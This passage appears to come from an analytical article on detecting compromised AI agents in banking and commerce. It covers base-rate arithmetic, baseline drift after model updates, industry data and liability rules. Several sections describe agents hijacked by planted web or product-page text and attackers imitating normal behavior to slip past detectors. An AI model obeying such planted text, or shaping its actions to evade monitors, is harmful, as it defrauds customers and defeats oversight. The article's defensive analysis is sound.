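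At most companies, a payment to an unknown account is a good warning sign. An exchange sends money to new addresses all day for its customers, so the destination alone would have been weak evidence. The amount should have been much stronger evidence, at least once the money was moving. The loss shows that no alarm stopped the theft in time, but the hijacked tool may still have behaved abnormally. To find out, investigators would have to compare the tool's actions during the months of preparation with its earlier record.

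### Bank fraud that adapts

Fraud against bank customers has to end in a payment or withdrawal that the bank can check, but the fraudster can often choose the amount and timing. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) tested this on real banking data and found that attackers with some knowledge of a bank's model could select fraudulent transactions that it missed.

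A fraudster who stays within a customer's habits can steal only a little at a time. If the customer rarely transfers more than €300, a thief who wants €30,000 without exceeding that amount needs at least 100 transfers. Each transfer gives the bank a chance to notice the theft. It also gives the customer one, since they may see an unfamiliar payment on a statement even if the bank's model classifies it as normal. The customer's check is weaker if they have delegated the account to an agent, because the agent that makes the payments may also read the statements.

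## Can detection work once agents are common?

A detector can flag most attacks and still be of little use if nearly all its alarms are false. The share of alarms that are false depends on the false-alarm rate and on the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are malicious. Agents add many innocent sessions, which lowers the base rate, and these sessions often look like attacks, which can raise the false-alarm rate.

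### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, an article from 2000 that extends a 1999 conference paper, imagines a small site whose computers produce 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 records in a million are intrusive. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

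$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid \neg I)}$$

$I$ is an intrusion and $A$ is an alarm, so $P(A\mid I)$ is the detection rate and $P(A\mid \neg I)$ is the false-alarm rate. Because almost all records are benign, the share of alarms that are genuine depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are genuine. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection.

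Axelsson counts ten records as one event, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means 100 false alarms a day and at most two genuine ones. A security officer might have time to investigate them all, but Axelsson expects the officer to start ignoring them. He found no experiments on how people respond to intrusion alarms, so he infers from research in settings such as power stations and paper mills that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. The anomaly detectors he compared all had false-alarm rates at least ten times his target.

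He concedes that the scenario fits stolen identities less well, because a masquerader may leave far more than ten records. More records give the detector more chances to catch a thief who uses a copied token for days, but they don't help much against a hijacked agent that makes one bad payment.

### One compromised session in 100,000

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day and one of them is compromised. This base rate is an assumption, since a company can't count the compromises it has missed. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms a day. At the 1.12% that Ben Salem reported for search profiling, it would produce about 1,100.

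| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per genuine alarm | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0.001% | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 10 | 9% |

At ten minutes per review, 100 false alarms take about 17 hours of work a day, which a large company could staff. But if good imitation cuts the detection rate to 10%, then in an average ten days the staff will see one genuine alarm among 1,000 false ones and miss nine compromised sessions.

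Test results can look much better than this because researchers include many attacks in their data. For example, 96.7% of TraceAegis's alarms on the clinic agent were correct. With the same detection rate and a false-alarm rate of about 3%, it would raise roughly 3,100 false alarms for each correct one here.

Small tests can't establish a low enough false-alarm rate. AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 600 false alarms a day at 100,000 runs a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 ordinary runs without a false alarm.

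The odds improve when attacks come in clusters. If one planted web page hijacks 50 agents in a day, a detector with a 10% detection rate will catch about five of them, so about five of that day's 105 alarms will be genuine. Investigators may also notice that those five agents had all read the same page.

### Ranking alarms by possible loss

An alarm is worth investigating only when the loss that could be prevented is greater than $c/p$, where $c$ is the cost of an investigation and $p$ is the share of alarms that are genuine. At €10 per investigation, this threshold is €1,000 if 1% of alarms are genuine and €10,000 if 0.1% are. An imitator who cuts the detection rate from 100% to 10% lowers $p$ about tenfold, and can therefore take about ten times as much per theft before an investigation is worth its cost.

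Alarms are harder to rank when an action, such as editing a supplier's bank details, has no price. The company would have to rank such an alarm by what the action makes possible. Ranking also can't help find compromised sessions that raised no alarm.

### Cheap checks before a block

A company can tolerate more false alarms if an alarm triggers a cheap check instead of blocking the agent. Suppose the detector catches 10% of imitators at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 30% at a rate of 5%. With the second setting, it flags 5,000 innocent sessions a day. Software then checks each one, for instance by comparing the payee's bank account with the supplier's signed contract. If that check wrongly fails 1% of innocent sessions and catches 90% of the compromised ones it sees, the results are:

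| | Alarm goes straight to staff | Cheap check first |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms for staff per day | 100 | 50 |
| Compromised sessions caught | 10% | 27% |
| False alarms per genuine alarm | 1,000 | 185 |

The simple check improves both figures in this invented example only because it uses evidence the attacker doesn't control. An imitation that passes the first behavioral score might also pass a second one based on the same log. Asking the principal to confirm also takes the company little effort, but 5,000 requests a day would again lead to careless approvals.

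### Automated logins stop being suspicious

Signs of automation become weaker evidence of fraud as more customers use agents. Suppose that in every 100,000 logins, criminals' bots make ten and harmless scripts make another ten. Half of the automated logins are then fraudulent. If customers' agents add 300 logins, the fraudulent share falls to about 3%, and if they add 2,500, it falls to 0.4%. An alarm at every automated login would then almost always be false, even though the detector detects automation as accurately as before and the amount of fraud hasn't changed.

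The British retailer John Lewis has already seen growth on that scale. AI agents' share of searches there rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, according to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Express Tribune. Their share of logins could be quite different.

Banks face a similar problem. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that unvetted agents were accessing American bank accounts and that banks including Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were trying to contain the risks. Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that in many cases customers had given an agent their username or password, against the bank's terms of service. *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts* (Shrivastav, 2026) adds that banks struggle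 to tell agents from people and to determine whether the customer consented. An agent using a password the customer shared may look much like a thief's bot using a stolen password.

### Baselines that don't last

*Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from the analytics vendor Exabeam, gives several reasons why it is hard to build a baseline for an agent. Many agents exist for only one job and disappear before a detector has learned what is normal for them. Two runs of the same workflow can also produce completely different sequences of actions, because the agent changes its plan based on what it finds.

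A single job may also use several credentials. An agent might read a file with one service account and send a message with another system's key, so each log contains only part of the job. Neither baseline would reveal that the agent sent the file it had just read. Several people may use the same agent through one service account, so its baseline mixes their work.

A company can partly solve the problem of short-lived agents by keeping one baseline for all agents with the same configuration. If it starts 500 invoice agents a day, each lasting an hour, it soon has plenty of data about invoice agents in general. This works less well for general assistants, because agents with the same configuration may do unrelated jobs.

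Model updates are a different problem because they can change many agents' behavior overnight. On a normal day, the accounts agent from the earlier examples reads 140 invoices, writes 50 ledger entries and makes ten payments. Suppose a new version of its model writes the 50 ledger entries in ten batches. The mix of reads, writes and payments changes from 70/25/5 percent to 87.5/6.25/6.25 percent, and the Hellinger score rises to 0.073, above the alarm threshold of 0.05. If 1,000 agents use the same model for the same job, all of them could raise false alarms at once.

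The company could train new baselines after each update. But training can take weeks, and the behavior of an attacker who is active during that period can become part of the new baseline. It would be safer to compare each agent with others that received the same update. If 990 of the 1,000 agents changed in the same way, the company could look more closely at the other ten. This requires knowing when the model changed, which is difficult if an outside vendor can update the model without notice.

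### Agents with one long-running job

Exabeam is much more optimistic about "digital workers", its term for agents with their own lasting accounts and permissions. Since a digital worker appears in the logs under one name, existing software can build a baseline for it as it would for an employee. Separate accounts fix the problem of mixed records, but an agent's behavior may be no more regular than a person's.

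Tests of agent detectors provide some indirect evidence. TraceAegis had a lower false-alarm rate on the clinic agent than on the purchasing agent, whose jobs take nearly twice as many tool calls. This fits the idea that simpler jobs are easier to model, but two agents are too few to establish it. Even the lower rate, about 3%, is 30 times the 0.1% assumed above. The detector that flagged two thirds of benign activity shows that a learned model of agent behavior can do far worse.

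Neither result compares an agent with a person. A fair test would give an accountant and an agent the same kind of invoices for several months, include at least one model update, and compare the detector's false-alarm rates for the two at the same detection rate.

### Arkose Labs' figures for July to September 2026

*AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports data from live banking, gaming, technology and travel sites, supplied by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. By the end of September, 65.2% of Arkose's customers had seen AI agents at steps such as login, registration or checkout. Arkose classed 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots.

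About 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity, so a site that refused every agent without one would turn away nearly all the legitimate ones. Identity schemes for agents therefore can't yet do much to separate good traffic from bad on these sites.

One agent, Instinct, used techniques that Arkose associates with attackers, and 96.8% of its sessions looked medium or high risk. Arkose linked none of them to an attack. If all of Instinct's sessions were innocent, a site that blocked medium- and high-risk sessions would wrongly block 96.8% of them. Meta's agent Muse, by contrast, appears on networks as an ordinary Chrome browser. Its sessions rose more than 30-fold in September, also without a known attack.

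These figures are good evidence that signs of automation are a poor guide to harm, but much weaker evidence about compromised agents. Lagonsin doesn't explain how Arkose decided which sessions were legitimate or linked to an attack. The article includes a count for only one kind of attack, fake-account registration, which a hijacked shopping agent doesn't need to attempt. Such an agent would log in to a real account, use its normal software and complete an ordinary checkout. Arkose could easily class that session as legitimate, and the customer might not dispute the payment until weeks later.

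The absence of known attacks by Instinct or Muse therefore doesn't show that nobody hijacked them. The 22.6% of agent sessions not classed as legitimate didn't necessarily come from compromised agents either, since criminals also run their own agents. Mitchell Davies, a researcher at Arkose, says the real question is "what did the agent come to do?" A hijacked agent's purpose can change during the session, when it reads planted text on a product page.

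### The warning from six banks

In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, NatWest, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a report on shopping agents, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. According to The Express Tribune, the banks said customers were enthusiastic but the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They objected to agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, and to agents that steer customers toward payment methods with weaker protection.

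*Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report, adds that the banks expect criminals to compromise agents as well as impersonate them. The banks also warn merchants to expect many more payment disputes and chargebacks, in which a bank takes a payment back from the merchant.

Press coverage of the report doesn't specify which fraud signals the banks expect to lose. According to *Assessing the impact of agentic commerce on issuer fraud detection*, a separate payments paper, card issuers stop receiving data about behavior, the device and the context of the purchase when an agent stands between the customer and the merchant. Issuers use these data to judge whether a payment is legitimate. NatWest's *The end of shopping as we know it* says that fraud prevention at checkout has to adapt to agents, and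 warns that the banks that process merchants' payments could block agents' transactions.

The six banks want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, explain how agents make decisions, and protect customers' data. They want customers and merchants to be free to choose among services that work together. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the banks also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment.

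Disclosing which purchases an agent made would let a bank keep separate baselines for the customer and the agent. Visa's *Security and Trust* says that agents' purchases on the Visa network get distinct transaction identifiers, so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. But if an agent types a card number into a website as a human shopper would, the purchase may never get such an identifier, and the bank would then add it to the customer's baseline.

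The audit record would help more against hijacking, because the bank could compare the payment with the customer's request. A payment for headphones looks wrong if the customer asked for printer paper, even if they often buy headphones. The record would have to come from a source the agent can't alter, such as the signed mandates in AP2.

### Who bears the loss

American law limits what consumers lose to unauthorized electronic transfers, but that protection may not cover an agent's mistakes. CBA, an American trade group for banks, warns that an exception in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act may apply to agents. Under that exception, if a consumer gives a card or login details to another person, who then makes payments the consumer didn't intend, the consumer may be liable instead of the bank.

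A hijacked agent is a harder case. The customer gave the agent access, which favors the bank. But the customer could argue that the payment was started by a thief who planted the instruction and whom the customer never gave access.

Payment vendors disagree about how liability is divided between banks and merchants. Outseer, which sells fraud prevention to card issuers, says that issuers are still liable. IXOPAY's *What the payments industry is telling us about trust in agentic commerce* says that the risk falls to merchants by default, because issuers can't verify an agent's identity and authority well enough to share the risk. Both are vendors' claims, and neither determines the outcome of a particular dispute.

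Any rule that depends on what the customer authorized also needs evidence of that authorization. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), on a November banking conference, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. The bank then can't tell whether the agent was hijacked, the agent misunderstood its instructions, or the customer regrets the purchase and is blaming the agent.

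Liability also affects how much anyone will spend on detection. In the earlier calculation, a €10 investigation was worthwhile for possible losses above €1,000 if 1% of alarms were genuine. A bank that can pass the loss to its customer has much less reason to investigate, and the customer has no fraud detector. The company that provides the agent may have the best evidence, but neither CBA nor the two vendors name it as the party that would pay.
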